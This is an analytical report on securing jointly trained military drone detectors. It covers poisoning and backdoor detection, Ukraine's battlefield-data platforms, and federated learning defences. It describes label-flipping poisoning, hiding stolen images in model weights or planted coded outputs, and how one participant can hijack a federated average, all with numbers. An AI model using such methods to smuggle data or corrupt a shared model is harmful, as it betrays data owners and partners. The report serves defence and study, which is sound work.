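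These figures affect how likely an audit is to find tampering. If analysts recognise 92% of wrong labels, checking 1,000 of C's images has about a 90% chance of finding at least one. If they recognise only 14% of altered pictures, the chance is about 30% for C's images and 6% for A's. The analysts would also wrongly flag about 90 untampered images in every 1,000. The rates for drone images could be quite different, because the test used tiny pictures of everyday objects and animals.

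The allies can measure their own recognition rate by planting known bad images. Banerjee and Aarne recommend this for testing automatic filters, and the method would also work for testing people. If A hides 50 mislabelled images in a batch and the analysts find 40, the recognition rate is about 80%. A must then remove all 50 before training.

Software can check every label in a dataset, but it must not learn from the labels it is checking. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) tested an attack that changed 3% of the labels in a set of 50,000 images. The check compared each image's label with those of the 20 most similar images. In one test, the false labels caused a model trained on them to mistake dogs for cats. When the check used that model to measure similarity, it ranked a wrong label as more suspicious than a right one only 55% of the time, because the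 model had learned to group the mislabelled dogs with the cats. With a public model not trained on those labels, the figure was 97%.

### Screening for anomalies

Screening software looks for images that differ from the rest of the data, including altered pictures that people miss. Three papers from autumn 2026 report high detection rates in tests. *SCR* (Yang, Huang et al., 2026) rebuilds each image's features from trusted images in the same category and looks for leftover differences that many images share. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao et al., 2026) screens captioned images for repeated phrases and mismatches between picture and text. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi et al., 2026) compares each image with 20 confirmed clean images and two confirmed poisoned ones.

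| Test | Poison found | False alarms | Where it did worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Over 99.5% on average, across 12 attacks | Under 2% of clean images | Very few trusted images per category |
| Li and colleagues | 98.4% on average, across 19 attack set-ups | 5.4% of clean examples | Removed 20% of a clean set from mixed sources |
| Han and colleagues | At least 480 of 500 altered images | About 1% of clean images at most | Found only half the poison in a harder dataset |

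At a 2% false alarm rate, software checking a million images would flag about 20,000 clean ones and at most 250 bad ones, so at most about one in 80 flagged images would be bad. Analysts could review the flagged images in about 56 hours, compared with 2,800 hours for the whole pool. But they would still miss most of the altered images if they judged them by eye.

The allies' poison would also be much more thinly spread than in most of these tests. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) argues that what matters is the poisoned share of the category under attack. If p is the poisoned share of the whole dataset and q is the category's original share, this is

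p / (q + p)

In a common test set with ten equal categories, if an attacker relabels 1% of all the images to move them into one other category, they make up about 9% of that category (0.01 / 0.11). If half the allies' pool shows birds and an attacker relabels 250 drone images as "bird", they make up 0.05% of the bird category, a share about 180 times lower. In one series of tests, Li and colleagues missed the poison at every rate they tried below 5% of the whole dataset.

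Yang and colleagues' method would not work on the drone detector without changes. It first looks for a category that stands out from the others. The detector has only two categories, "drone" and "bird", which are equally far from their midpoint, so neither can stand out and the software would flag nothing. Skipping this step raised false alarms to between 47% and 63%, so the allies would have to divide their images into many types of drone, bird and aircraft, with about 30 trusted images of each.

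Those trusted images need checking too. When Zeng and colleagues put one poisoned image among the 100 that an older detector relied on, its detection rate fell from 99.95% to about 3%. The allies should choose images whose labels they can confirm independently, such as footage of their own drones in joint exercises.

Liezenga and colleagues also built a tool to detect the patches they had added to pictures of military vehicles. They trained software to compress and rebuild ordinary photographs, expecting it to rebuild unfamiliar patches badly. Given one patched vehicle image and one clean one, the tool ranked the patched one as more suspicious 94% of the time. It needed only 99 clean military images to set its baseline. However, it barely detected patches 15 pixels wide or smaller in images 320 pixels wide, and the team did not expect it to work on poisoned data without patches.

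Older screening methods work much better against some attacks than others. In *RPP* (2026), activation clustering caught 97.8% of the poisoned images in a simple attack but 9.3% in a stealthier one, where it also flagged 26.7% of the clean images. The allies should therefore run several kinds of screen. They should also keep the exact settings secret, as Banerjee and Aarne recommend, so that an attacker cannot practise against them.

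Even an imperfect screen makes poisoning harder. If it removes 99% of poisoned images, an attacker who wants 250 to survive has to insert 25,000, a quarter of C's contribution. A sample audit would almost certainly reveal wrong labels on that scale. The same screen offers much less protection for a language model trained on a large part of the web, where even a thousand times as much poison would still be a tiny share of the text.

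### Training with and without the new data

A good detection score does not guarantee a safe model. In one test, Li and colleagues removed 91% of the poisoned examples, but the attack still succeeded 94% of the time, slightly more than before the removal. Dey and Islam compared their check with another method that had the better detection score in two of four attacks. In the dog-and-cat attack, the model trained on data cleaned by the other method produced the attacker's intended output 2.6 times as often as the model trained on data cleaned by their check.

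The allies should therefore train one trial detector on the 900,000 images from A and B and another on the full million. Training both would take about 13 hours on the host's eight processors. Two detectors trained on the same images can differ a little because training starts from random weights. The allies should therefore run the comparison three times, which would take a total of about 40 hours.

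They then need to compare results for each type of drone and landscape. C's images might raise detection over snow from 60% to 90%, as the allies hoped. But if detection of one type of drone falls from 90% to 20% at the same time, they should examine every picture of that type. Small changes mean less, since a fall from 90% to 85% on 200 test pictures is only ten pictures and may be chance.

C must not supply all the test pictures, or the same false labels could appear in both the training and the test data. A and B could film known drones over snow themselves during an exercise in C.

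Images that fail should go into quarantine, where no training job can read them. The joint guidance advises against storing suspicious data, but Liezenga and colleagues prefer to keep it because it can show what an opponent is trying to do. Keeping it on a separate, locked system seems the better choice for allies, since C will need the images to find out what went wrong.

### Base models and outside datasets

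Allies that start from a model a company trained on web images can ask the developer for evidence as well as assurances. NSA advises buyers to consider requiring a formal certificate for outside datasets and models, and it encourages developers to show how they filtered their data and what their tests found. This evidence is more useful than the certificate, which covers only known poisoning.

A, B and C should ask for a list of the base model's data sources, the names of any earlier models it builds on, and a signed hash of the weights. The hash lets them confirm they received the file the developer tested. For datasets collected from the web, the guidance suggests using a picture and caption only if the pair appears on many different sites, so that an attacker would have to control many of them. Organisations that cannot check such data properly should not use it.

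Testing the finished base model is not a dependable substitute. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) tested two programs that search for backdoors in models. Their developers had reported detection rates of 95% and 100% when 5% of the training data was poisoned. With 0.1% poisoned, the rates in the paper's tests were 54% and 72%. If the allies cannot get good evidence about a base model, they could train trial detectors from two unrelated base models and investigate any images on which the two detectors disagree. The public model that helps them compare labels needs the same scrutiny.

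### Questioning an ally's images

The screens will probably flag C more often than A or B, even if C has done nothing wrong, because the software looks for unusual pictures and C supplies most of the pictures of drones over snow. Li and colleagues warn against treating the removal of a contributor's data as proof of malicious intent. Their warning matters here because they report a 20% false alarm rate on clean data from mixed sources, and the allies' pool is mixed by design. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* also reports unexplained false alarms on one unpoisoned dataset.

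Running the same checks on every delivery, including A's, is the simplest way to avoid seeming to accuse C, because C then knows that an inspection is routine. The inspector described in the draft terms can report the error rate for A's images.

Inspectors can also use the error rates to judge what is normal. If they find 20 wrong labels in 1,000 of A's images and 24 in 1,000 of C's, the difference may well be chance. But if all 24 of C's errors label the same type of drone as a bird, the pattern is worth asking about, even though the total is normal.

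That question should be about the images, not C's motives. A could send C the image numbers and hashes and ask which camera took each image, who labelled it and whether anyone changed the label later. A could also mix the doubtful images with some of its own and ask C's analysts to relabel them all without knowing which are in dispute. If C's analysts now agree with A, the original labels were probably mistaken or tampered with, and the log may show whose account to examine. If they stand by the original labels, A may have misread the images.

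While C investigates, the allies should keep only the doubtful images in quarantine, and they can train on the rest if those images pass. The draft terms already require each ally to report a suspected false label within 24 hours. The allies could add a seven-day deadline for C's first answer and a rule that C does not lose access to the detector if it promptly reports its own mistake. Without that rule, C would have a reason to keep quiet about bad labels that A and B might never find.

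## Letting allies train on data they cannot take away

Under the draft terms, C can train the common detector on A's 540,000 ordinary images but cannot view them. Ukraine has offered British companies a similar arrangement for its battlefield recordings. In a closed training environment like this, developers send their software to the data, and only the results come out. The owner keeps the recordings, but the developers have to rely on data they may never fully see.

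### Ukraine's two platforms

Ukraine launched the Brave1 Dataroom in January 2026. According to the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's announcement, *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom*, it runs on software from the American company Palantir and holds visual and thermal images of aerial targets, including the Shahed attack drones that Russia sends in large numbers. Developers use the images to train interceptor drones to find and hit such targets autonomously. Only Ukrainian companies could use the Dataroom at launch, mainly because the data was so sensitive (Gosselin-Malo, 2026, *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training*).

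The ministry's own innovation centre developed a separate platform, Avengers AI Labs, which foreign partners can join. The same team built DELTA, the battlefield map that supplies most of the recordings.

| | Brave1 Dataroom | Avengers AI Labs |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Palantir | The ministry's innovation centre |
| Data | Visual and thermal images of aerial targets | More than 5 million labelled frames of ground and aerial targets |
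| First purpose | Interceptor drones | Drones and other autonomous systems |
| Users | More than 100 Ukrainian companies by June 2026 | Ukrainian companies, and up to 12 British ones |

The figure for the Dataroom's users comes from *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*, another of the ministry's announcements.

On 12 March 2026, Ukraine's government adopted Resolution No. 310, which let partners train models on the ministry's platform. Ukraine had already shared some combat data with allies before then. In April it promised German partners access to data from DELTA and other systems, Antoniuk reports. Britain signed an AI partnership with Ukraine on 24 August, and both governments describe Britain as the first foreign partner to use Avengers AI Labs.

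On 25 September the British Ministry of Defence invited up to a dozen companies to propose uses for the platform, according to *Ukraine's deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (Livingstone, 2026). The ministry is especially interested in drones that keep working when communications are poor or satellite navigation fails.

The August agreement settles little about how the data will be protected. The UK government's *Joint Declaration of Intent* promises to respect each side's sovereignty over its data and to provide safeguards on data, intellectual property and exports. It leaves the details to further arrangements, due within a few months, and creates no legal obligations. Any binding limits on the British companies would therefore have to come from those arrangements or from the companies' own contracts.

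### From application to trained model

Asters, a Ukrainian law firm, sets out the rules in *Defence Innovations, AI and Intellectual Property in the Defence Industrial Sector*. Combined with what Ukrainian officials have described, they give this procedure:

1. A company writes to Ukraine's Ministry of Defence with details of its business and proof that it is eligible.
2. The ministry has 30 days to review the proposal. It rejects companies with Russian links among their owners or managers, companies under sanctions and companies that operate in occupied territory.
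3. The two sides sign an agreement. This must cover the territory and period of use, confidentiality, any payment, subcontractors, liability and how the ministry will monitor compliance.
4. The ministry anonymises the data and releases it after a delay, to avoid endangering soldiers who are still fighting.
5. The company sends in its code for training and testing a model, and the platform runs it.
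6. The company receives a trained model but cannot download the recordings.

A foreign defence ministry joins through a treaty or an access agreement instead. The resolution excludes Russia and any state that is under EU restrictions on arms transfers, has serious weaknesses in its money-laundering controls, or is on Ukraine's list of offshore zones.

The last step, taking a model off the platform, is the least clear. A model has to run on a drone to guide it, so at least some models must leave. The resolution counts AI models as military goods, and Asters explains that the ministry may export such goods if Ukraine's export control service authorises it. Officials could block a model by refusing authorisation, but the ministry's announcements do not describe any technical check on the weights.

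It is also unclear how much of the data developers can see. In UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine’s Exclusive War Data Trains AI*, Yurii Myronenko, the ministry's inspector general, described developers submitting code to a secure platform. Livingstone reports that British companies work inside a secure perimeter. If that work includes viewing frames on a screen, someone could photograph the screen.

### What five million frames can teach

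Avengers AI Labs has five times as many frames as A, B and C have pooled images, but frames from the same video can be almost identical. At 25 frames a second, five million frames would be only about 56 hours of continuous video.

The ministry's collection is probably much more varied than that. In *Ukraine is the first country in the world to open real battlefield data*, published in March, the ministry described millions of frames from tens of thousands of combat flights. If five million frames came from 50,000 flights, each flight would have supplied 100 on average. A company would still need to know whether those 100 show one tank from slightly different angles or several targets in different places.

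The ministry says in *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* that the system finds 70% of "all enemy targets" in drone video, but it does not explain how it tested this. "All enemy targets" may mean only those that analysts marked, in which case a tank they all overlooked would not count as a miss.

The figure also leaves out false alarms. Suppose a video contains 1,000 targets and the system finds 700, a detection rate of 70%. If it also raises 100 false alarms, 88% of its alerts are correct, but if it raises 2,100, only 25% are.

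An average detection rate can also hide a weakness against one type of target. A system that finds 675 of 900 vehicles and 25 of 100 Shaheds has a detection rate of 70%, but would be nearly useless for air defence. Euromaidan Press interviewed more than a dozen developers, drone makers and military insiders for *9,000 drones, terabytes a day*. One developer for Ukraine's National Guard explained that spotting a distant Shahed is a different problem from tracking a small quadcopter 200 metres away, and that each needs its own training and tests. This is a reason to expect detection rates to differ between targets.

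### What leaves with the model

When Ukraine opened the platform, its defence minister said partners could train models without Ukraine giving away sensitive data, as Reuters reported in *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models*. The claim is plausible for the raw footage. Myronenko said developers cannot copy or extract the data, and UNITED24 Media reports that the platform follows American government security guidelines and that major firms audit it every year.

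The claim is weaker if it covers everything the footage reveals. A detector that recognises camouflaged tanks keeps that ability wherever it goes, and Russian troops could obtain it by capturing a British drone that carries the detector. No exit check can remove this risk, because recognising tanks is the detector's purpose.

Anonymising a video by removing its coordinates makes the unit that recorded it harder to locate, and a delay before sharing gives that unit time to move, but neither measure hides how far a particular infrared camera can see.

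Developers may accidentally take out traces of images that their model has memorised. A dishonest developer could do this deliberately, because the submitted code has to read the frames to train on them.

Training code could hide stolen images in the weights of the detector it produces. A detector with 25 million weights, each stored as a 32-bit number, takes up 100 megabytes. If the code replaced the last 8 bits of every weight with image data, each weight would change by less than one part in 32,000, so the detector would work much as before. The replaced bits would hold 25 megabytes, or 250 images of 100 kilobytes each. A company that took out a new version every week could smuggle out 13,000 images in a year.

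The platform can destroy images hidden this way by rounding every weight to 16 bits, which discards the last bits and rarely does much harm to a detector. But a developer could also train the detector to give coded answers to meaningless pictures, and those answers might survive rounding. At one bit per answer, leaking a 100-kilobyte image would take 800,000 answers, but leaking a location anywhere on Earth to within a couple of metres would take only about 50. This is a good reason to strip coordinates from the data before any outside code reads it.

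An exit check should therefore cover everything the company receives, including error messages and training logs. A one-megabyte log has room for ten images.

| What leaves | Possible leak | Check before release |
|---|---|---|
| Model file | Images hidden in the weights | Require a fixed file format and round the weights |
| Model's answers | Coded replies that the training code planted | Have the platform's staff read the code, then build and run it themselves |
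| Traces of rare frames | An outsider recovers or recognises them | Try to recover them, and compare the model with one trained without those frames |
| Logs and error messages | Pixels or text that the code copied | Release only an agreed list of scores |
| Recognition ability | An enemy tests its equipment against the model | Limit where the company may deploy the model, and record every copy |

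After the checks, the platform should sign a hash of the approved file so that nobody can swap in a different file on the way out. A licence could then name that hash and the countries where the company may use the model.

These checks would slow development, and reading the code would also expose the company's methods to Ukraine. The two sides could agree on a small standard training program, with an approved list of settings that companies may change. That would suit ordinary detectors better than new kinds of AI, which may require a company to write its own training code.

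A, B and C face the same problem on their host. If C wrote the training program, it could hide A's images in the common detector, so it is safest for A's staff to build the program from code that all three allies have read.

### Judging data from outside

Several people Euromaidan Press interviewed warned that battlefield recordings vary greatly in quality. A second National Guard developer said good labels mattered far more than the quality of the model. Merlin Hipp, whose German company Lancelot Systems works in Ukraine, put more weight on quantity and said his company's AI had trained on millions of videos. A British company cannot browse the whole dataset to settle this for its own product, but it can ask for evidence that reveals little about individual frames.

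It could start with counts of frames by target, distance, season and camera type, along with the number of flights. If the dataset held 400,000 frames of tanks but only 2,000 of Shaheds at night, a company developing night interceptors would know to look elsewhere. The Dataroom might suit the company better, since its data covers different weather, times of day and sensors.

An independent inspector could check the labels on a random sample of frames. If 20 of 1,000 frames were mislabeled, the error rate for the whole collection would probably be between 1% and 3%. At 2%, 100,000 of five million frames would be mislabeled. The inspector should also report which targets the errors affect.

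The company should also ask the platform to keep frames from the same flight together when it splits the data into training and test sets. Otherwise, the detector may train on one frame of a tank and be tested on an almost identical frame taken a twenty-fifth of a second later. It could then score 95% on the test and do much worse on a new flight.

The company would get the best evidence from its own test images of known vehicles and drones. It could train the same detector on 50,000, 500,000 and five million frames, then compare how the three versions perform on those images. If they found 60%, 75% and 76% of the targets, the last 4.5 million frames would have added little for that purpose. To run this test, the company must either take all three models off the platform or upload its test images. It may be reluctant to share the images, and Ukraine may be reluctant to release three models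 when the company needs only one. Even if the company runs the test, it could miss a backdoor.

### What Ukraine gains and what the governments have not disclosed

Ukraine wants better autonomous weapons sooner. Britain offers its universities, researchers and technology companies in return, according to the Prime Minister's Office. Reuters also sees a political benefit for Ukraine, which is trying to keep its allies' interest and funding in the fifth year of full-scale war. Lunden (2026) suggests in *UK gets its hands on Ukraine’s Avengers AI data* that Ukraine may eventually earn money from the data as well.

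The price for British companies is not public. Ukrainian companies use the platform's intellectual property free of charge, but Asters does not mention the same promise to foreign companies. In July 2026, Ukraine introduced a general procedure for licensing state-owned defence technology. Baker McKenzie (2026), an international law firm, explains that licensees pay fees by default but can get free non-exclusive licences for some uses, including defence needs and research. At least 25% of the fees go to the inventors. It is unclear whether this procedure applies to Avengers AI Labs.

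Neither government has said publicly who will own the trained models or whether Ukraine will receive copies. The declaration provides for sharing the partnership's results with trusted allies by mutual agreement, which suggests Ukraine would have a say. But the declaration is non-binding, so it would not stop a company from selling its detector to a third country.

The uses a contract permits matter too. One British pilot project combines Ukrainian data with buried fibre-optic cables to protect military bases from "protestors and hostile actors". Drone video would be of little use in training such a sensor, so the project probably relies on other Ukrainian data. Britain is also considering using the Avengers data to identify targets, according to a defence source cited in *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification* (Rozouvan, 2026). A contract that allowed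 "defence" uses without specifying which would cover both, although Ukrainians might feel very differently about them.

The ministry's announcements about the Dataroom do not specify who owns the datasets or whether Palantir can keep them or use them elsewhere, EconoTimes reports in *Ukraine Gives Vetted Defense Developers Battlefield Data Through Palantir Software*. Palantir wrote in 2020 that it does not reuse its clients' data for its own purposes, but this was a general policy, not a term of the Ukrainian agreement. Valerii Markus, a Ukrainian serviceman, has publicly questioned what Ukraine receives for sharing its combat data. Publishing the agreement's main terms would answer him without revealing any military secrets.

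### NATO's cloud for Ukrainian data

Ukraine also wants to give NATO large amounts of battlefield data through JATEC, their joint centre in Poland. In November 2025, NATO's Tom Goffus said he hoped a cloud for this data would be operational in January 2026, according to Defense One's *NATO has built a cloud for Ukraine’s classified battle data*. At the time, NATO still had no policy for accrediting the cloud as safe to use. Goffus spoke before the target date, so his remarks do not show whether the cloud opened on time.

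NATO's analysts could search recordings in its cloud for things nobody had thought to look for, such as a new angle of attack. This would be much harder for a company that can only submit training code. But if Ukraine sends copies to NATO's cloud, it has to rely on NATO to control who opens them, as Goffus proposes. On its own platform, Ukraine controls access and can refuse the next training job.

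## Training one model on data that stays in several countries

A, B and C could also train the detector through federated learning, without moving any images to the host. Each ally trains the model on its own computers and shares only the model weights. Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs also keeps images with their owner, but it has one data owner rather than several. The drawbacks are that the allies can't inspect each other's images and that a hostile participant can tamper with the model directly.

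### One round of training

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced the method at Google for data on people's phones. For the three allies, a round would go like this:

1. A coordinating server sends the current weights to all three.
2. Each ally trains the detector on its own images, for example by going through them once.
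3. Each ally sends its new weights back to the server.
4. The server averages them and starts the next round with the result.

The average gives more influence to countries with more images:

w = Σ<sub>k</sub> (n<sub>k</sub>/n) w<sub>k</sub>

Here w<sub>k</sub> is the set of weights from country k, n<sub>k</sub> is its number of images and n is the total. For the allies, this is

w = 0.6 w<sub>A</sub> + 0.3 w<sub>B</sub> + 0.1 w<sub>C</sub>

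Averaging works only because everyone starts each round from the same weights. McMahan and colleagues averaged two models that read handwritten digits. The average was better than both models when they had started from the same weights and trained on different pictures, but much worse than either when they had started from different random weights.

If each ally uses one processor that handles 500 images a second, A needs 20 minutes per round to process its 600,000 images, and C needs just over three minutes for its 100,000. The server has to wait for A in every round, so 100 rounds take about 33 hours. Each ally also uploads a 100-megabyte file every round, for a total of 10 gigabytes, which is as much as C would send if it handed over all its images.

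### How one country can take over the average

It is easier to follow an attack by looking at updates, the changes that each country makes to the weights in a round. For one particular weight, suppose A's update is 0.9 and B's is 1.1. If C honestly sends 1.0, the weighted average is 0.97. If C sends 30, the average is

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 1.1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.87

C can get any result it wants if it can guess the other two updates. To make the average −5, for example, it would send −58.7. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proved that no weighted average can withstand even one malicious participant. An intruder who controls C's training computer can send the same numbers, even if C's government is honest.

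Clipping limits the damage. The server measures the length of each update (the square root of the sum of its squared numbers) and scales any update over a set limit down to that limit. With a limit of 2, C's 30 becomes 2 and the average falls to 1.07.

*RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) tested clipping, which limits the size of each participant's update, on an image classifier. Without clipping, one participant out of 40 could make the model classify green cars as birds by sending a single greatly enlarged update. Clipping stopped this, and also stopped an attacker who took part in every round, with hardly any loss of accuracy. It worked much less well when the attacker targeted rare pictures, such as planes in one airline's colours. C's pictures of drones over snow are similarly rare, and C would also be one participant in three, so A and B should expect less protection than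 in these tests.

The server could instead take the median of the updates for each weight, which is 1.1 in the example whether C sends 30 or 30,000. If fewer than half the participants are malicious, the median always lies within the range of the honest values. But it ignores that A has six times as many images as C, and it can discard information found only in C's data. Suppose one weight matters only for drones over snow, so A and B send 0 and C honestly sends 1. The average is 0.1 but the median is 0, so the detector may never learn to recognise those drones. *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?* (2025) points out that honest differences of this kind also make malicious updates harder to detect.

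Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, selects the one update that is closest to its neighbours. With n participants, of whom up to f may be malicious, each update V<sub>i</sub> gets the score

s(i) = Σ ‖V<sub>i</sub> − V<sub>j</sub>‖²

where the sum covers its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours. The lowest score wins. If five countries send 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3 and 30, and one may be malicious, each update has two neighbours. The score of 1.0 is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, the lowest of the five, while the score of 30 is about 1,659.

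With three countries, one of them assumed malicious, Krum scores each update against 3 − 1 − 2 = 0 neighbours, so every score is zero and Krum cannot distinguish between the updates. Its guarantee requires at least 2f + 3 participants, where f is the number of malicious ones, so withstanding one takes five participants and withstanding two takes seven.

One variant of Krum has a guarantee that covers three countries, but it is weak. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version that compares each update with one more neighbour than the original does, and proves a guarantee whenever fewer than half the participants are malicious. With one malicious participant out of three, the chosen update lies within about 3.4 times the spread of the honest updates from their average. If the honest countries, A and B, send 0.9 and 1.1, the error is at most 0.34.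 If they send 0 and 4 because their images differ, the limit rises to 6.8.

Having enough participants does not guarantee safety either. *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (2018) describes a test with ten participants in which Krum selected the malicious update in 26 of 40 rounds and the attacker achieved its aim. Newer rules do better against known attacks. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (2025) reports a rule that neutralises many of them and reduces accuracy only slightly when nobody attacks.

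Three allies would do better to compare each update with trusted data than to rely on a majority. In a method called FLTrust, the server trains on a small set of trusted images and uses the result as a reference. Each country's update then gets the weight

max(0, cos θ)

where θ is the angle between that update and the reference. An update at 60 degrees to the reference gets a weight of 0.5, and one at 90 degrees or more gets none. The trusted images must include drones over snow, or the server may discount C's honest updates.

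### Hiding an update also hides poison

All these defences work best when the server can read each country's update. But researchers have reconstructed private training examples from updates alone, so A may refuse to show its updates to a server that B or C can read.

Secure aggregation addresses this by letting the server learn only the total. Each pair of allies secretly agrees on a random number, which one of them adds to its contribution and the other subtracts. In the example, the weighted contributions are 0.54 from A, 0.33 from B and 3.00 from C. If the pairs choose 12 (A and B), 7 (A and C) and 4 (B and C), the server receives:

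- From A: 0.54 + 12 + 7 = 19.54
- From B: 0.33 − 12 + 4 = −7.67
- From C: 3.00 − 7 − 4 = −8.00

The total is still 3.87 because the random numbers cancel out. But while they protect A's secrets from the server, they also prevent it from seeing that C's poisoned update is enormous. The server can no longer take a median or run Krum either.

With only three members, the secrecy is also weak, because A and B can together subtract their contributions from the total and recover C's exactly. With only two members, there would be no secrecy, since each could subtract its own contribution to find the other's.

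Researchers have proposed several compromises. In Lycklama and colleagues' system, each participant attaches a zero-knowledge proof that its hidden update is within the size limit, which reveals nothing else about the update. The system can handle models as large as those developers use in practice, but it has the same weakness as clipping on rare images. *Armadillo* (2025) also checks hidden updates, but its tests only cover updates of up to about 16,000 numbers, and the allies' detector has 25 million weights.

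*ByzSFL* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) checks more than the size of updates. Each participant calculates its own FLTrust score and proves that it did so correctly, while two servers combine the encrypted updates. Fan and colleagues report that the method is about 100 times faster than earlier ones, with comparable protection. It would suit three allies better than a median, but they would still need good trusted images.

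*Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) describes another proposal, FedGT, which looks for bad participants by testing groups of them. This works badly with three allies because the server could work out each ally's contribution from the group totals. If the totals were 0.87 for A and B, 3.54 for A and C, and 3.33 for B and C, A's contribution would be (0.87 + 3.54 − 3.33) / 2 = 0.54, and the server could calculate the other two in the same way.

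### What each privacy method hides

Four methods can hide data or updates during training, and the allies could combine them.

| Method | What it hides | From whom | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure multi-party computation | Each ally's input | The computers doing the work, unless they collude | Heavy traffic between computers |
| Homomorphic encryption | Updates while a server combines them | A server without the decryption key | Slow, except for simple sums |
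| Confidential computing | Images, updates and weights in memory | The host's staff and the cloud company | Trust in the chip's maker |
| Differential privacy | The influence of any one image | Anyone who receives the model | Lower accuracy |

**Secure multi-party computation** splits each number into random-looking parts. C could split 3.00 into 41.20 and −38.20, then send one part to a server in A and the other to a server in B. Neither server can read C's number, but if each adds up the parts it holds, their two totals add up to the sum of the original numbers. Checking the size of an update requires multiplication, so the servers have to exchange extra messages. *PINE* (2023) and *PRECAD* (2021) describe such checks. C has to trust that A and B will not combine their parts. The NSA recommends multi-party computation for training across several sites, but warns that the amount of computing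 required may limit the use of such techniques.

Homomorphic encryption allows a server to calculate with numbers it can't read. Under the Paillier scheme, multiplying two encrypted numbers produces an encryption of their sum. In a toy version with the public number 15, 3 might encrypt to 53 and 4 to 223. The server computes

53 × 223 mod 225 = 119

and whoever holds the key decrypts 119 to get 7. With a realistic 2,048-bit key, each encrypted number takes up 4,096 bits. If the allies encrypted every 32-bit weight separately, their 100-megabyte update would grow to 12.8 gigabytes, though they could pack several weights into one encrypted number. Paillier would also fail against a large quantum computer, since it relies on the difficulty of factoring, as RSA does.

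Schemes like Paillier can add encrypted updates but cannot run Krum or take a median. Fully homomorphic encryption can do any calculation, but Fan and colleagues report that the simpler schemes are at least 85 times more efficient. With either kind, the allies should split the key among themselves, because anyone who held the whole key could read everyone's updates.

Confidential computing uses a processor that keeps data encrypted in memory and decrypts it only inside a protected area. Before sending any images, B could request a signed report of the program the processor is running, and withhold them if the program is not the approved one. This would protect the images during training, which customer-held keys cannot do. The protected area could also read each ally's update and release only the median, which would ease the conflict between hiding updates and checking them.

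Computing inside a processor's protected area is usually much faster than homomorphic encryption because the processor works with unencrypted numbers there. But the allies have to trust the manufacturer, which is probably American. Researchers have also repeatedly extracted secrets from such processors, and A's staff would have physical access to the machines in their own building.

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about a single example from the finished model. A training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one example, and for any set S of possible results,

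P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A smaller ε means stronger protection, and δ allows a small chance that the protection is weaker. Suppose an adversary thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain picture was in the pool. If δ is 0, seeing a model with ε = 1 can raise this to at most 73%, but with ε = 8 it could rise to 99.97%. The allies should therefore ask for the value of ε rather than accept a promise of "differential privacy".

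Developers usually achieve the guarantee by clipping each example's influence and adding random noise. How much noise they need depends very much on what they want to hide. If updates are clipped at 2, hiding whether A took part in a round requires enough noise to cover a shift of up to 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 in the average. With ε = 1, a standard method adds noise with an average size of 1.2, which is larger than the honest average of 0.97 and would obscure it. Hiding one image among a million takes far less noise, because one image can shift the average by only about 0.000002. But the detector has 25 million weights, and each round weakens the protection. By the simplest calculation, 100 rounds at ε = 0.1 add up to ε = 10.

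The method also protects only individual images. If all 60,000 of A's infrared pictures show the same limit on the camera's range, the detector can still learn that limit.

Kotevska, Carlson and colleagues (2026) warn in *From Pilots to Production* that differential privacy can substantially reduce a model's usefulness. Researchers have reduced this loss in controlled tests, but nobody has yet confirmed the improvement on very large models in real use. The allies would have to measure the loss on their own detector, especially over snow, because the added noise tends to obscure rare examples first.

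### Trials in defence and between countries

The most advanced trial with sensitive data took place within one country, the United States. Its three nuclear weapons laboratories, Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, trained a shared language model called Chandler while each kept its own data. Sandia Lab News' *Three national security laboratories, one AI model* (2025) reports that the laboratories exchanged and averaged weights after each phase of training. Their executives had signed a single memorandum covering data management and the transfer of weights.

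Kotevska and colleagues describe tests in which the three laboratories continued training models with 1, 8 and 70 billion weights on recent scientific papers divided evenly among the sites. On chips from two manufacturers, training sped up almost in proportion to the number of machines, up to 32. Memory was the first bottleneck, since one copy of the largest model took up about 130 gigabytes. The laboratories later moved the system to classified computers and used it to train models on proprietary data from all three.

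This is strong evidence that the method can work on classified machines. It is weaker evidence that the method can work across an alliance, because all three laboratories answer to the same government. The reported tests also measured speed rather than accuracy, and did not include a malicious participant. Kotevska and colleagues add that nobody has measured how much the weights leak in a real system of this size.

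A civilian trial offers better evidence on accuracy. Four American supercomputers jointly trained a model with seven billion weights on 3.3 million chemistry examples, according to *Scalable Cross-Facility Federated Learning for Scientific Foundation Models on Multiple Supercomputers* (2026). Each site had different kinds of chemistry problem, much as C has most of the snow. Over eight rounds, the loss on test data fell from 1.39 to 0.37, and the shared model beat every model that a site had trained alone. Matching a model trained on all the data in one place would be a harder test.

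The researchers had reserved time on all four machines. In a smaller trial without reservations, unpredictable queues could take up most of the training time. In a simulation, a method that accounts for the queues reached the target accuracy 60% faster than older methods. Armies would face similar delays whenever a site needed its computers for something more urgent.

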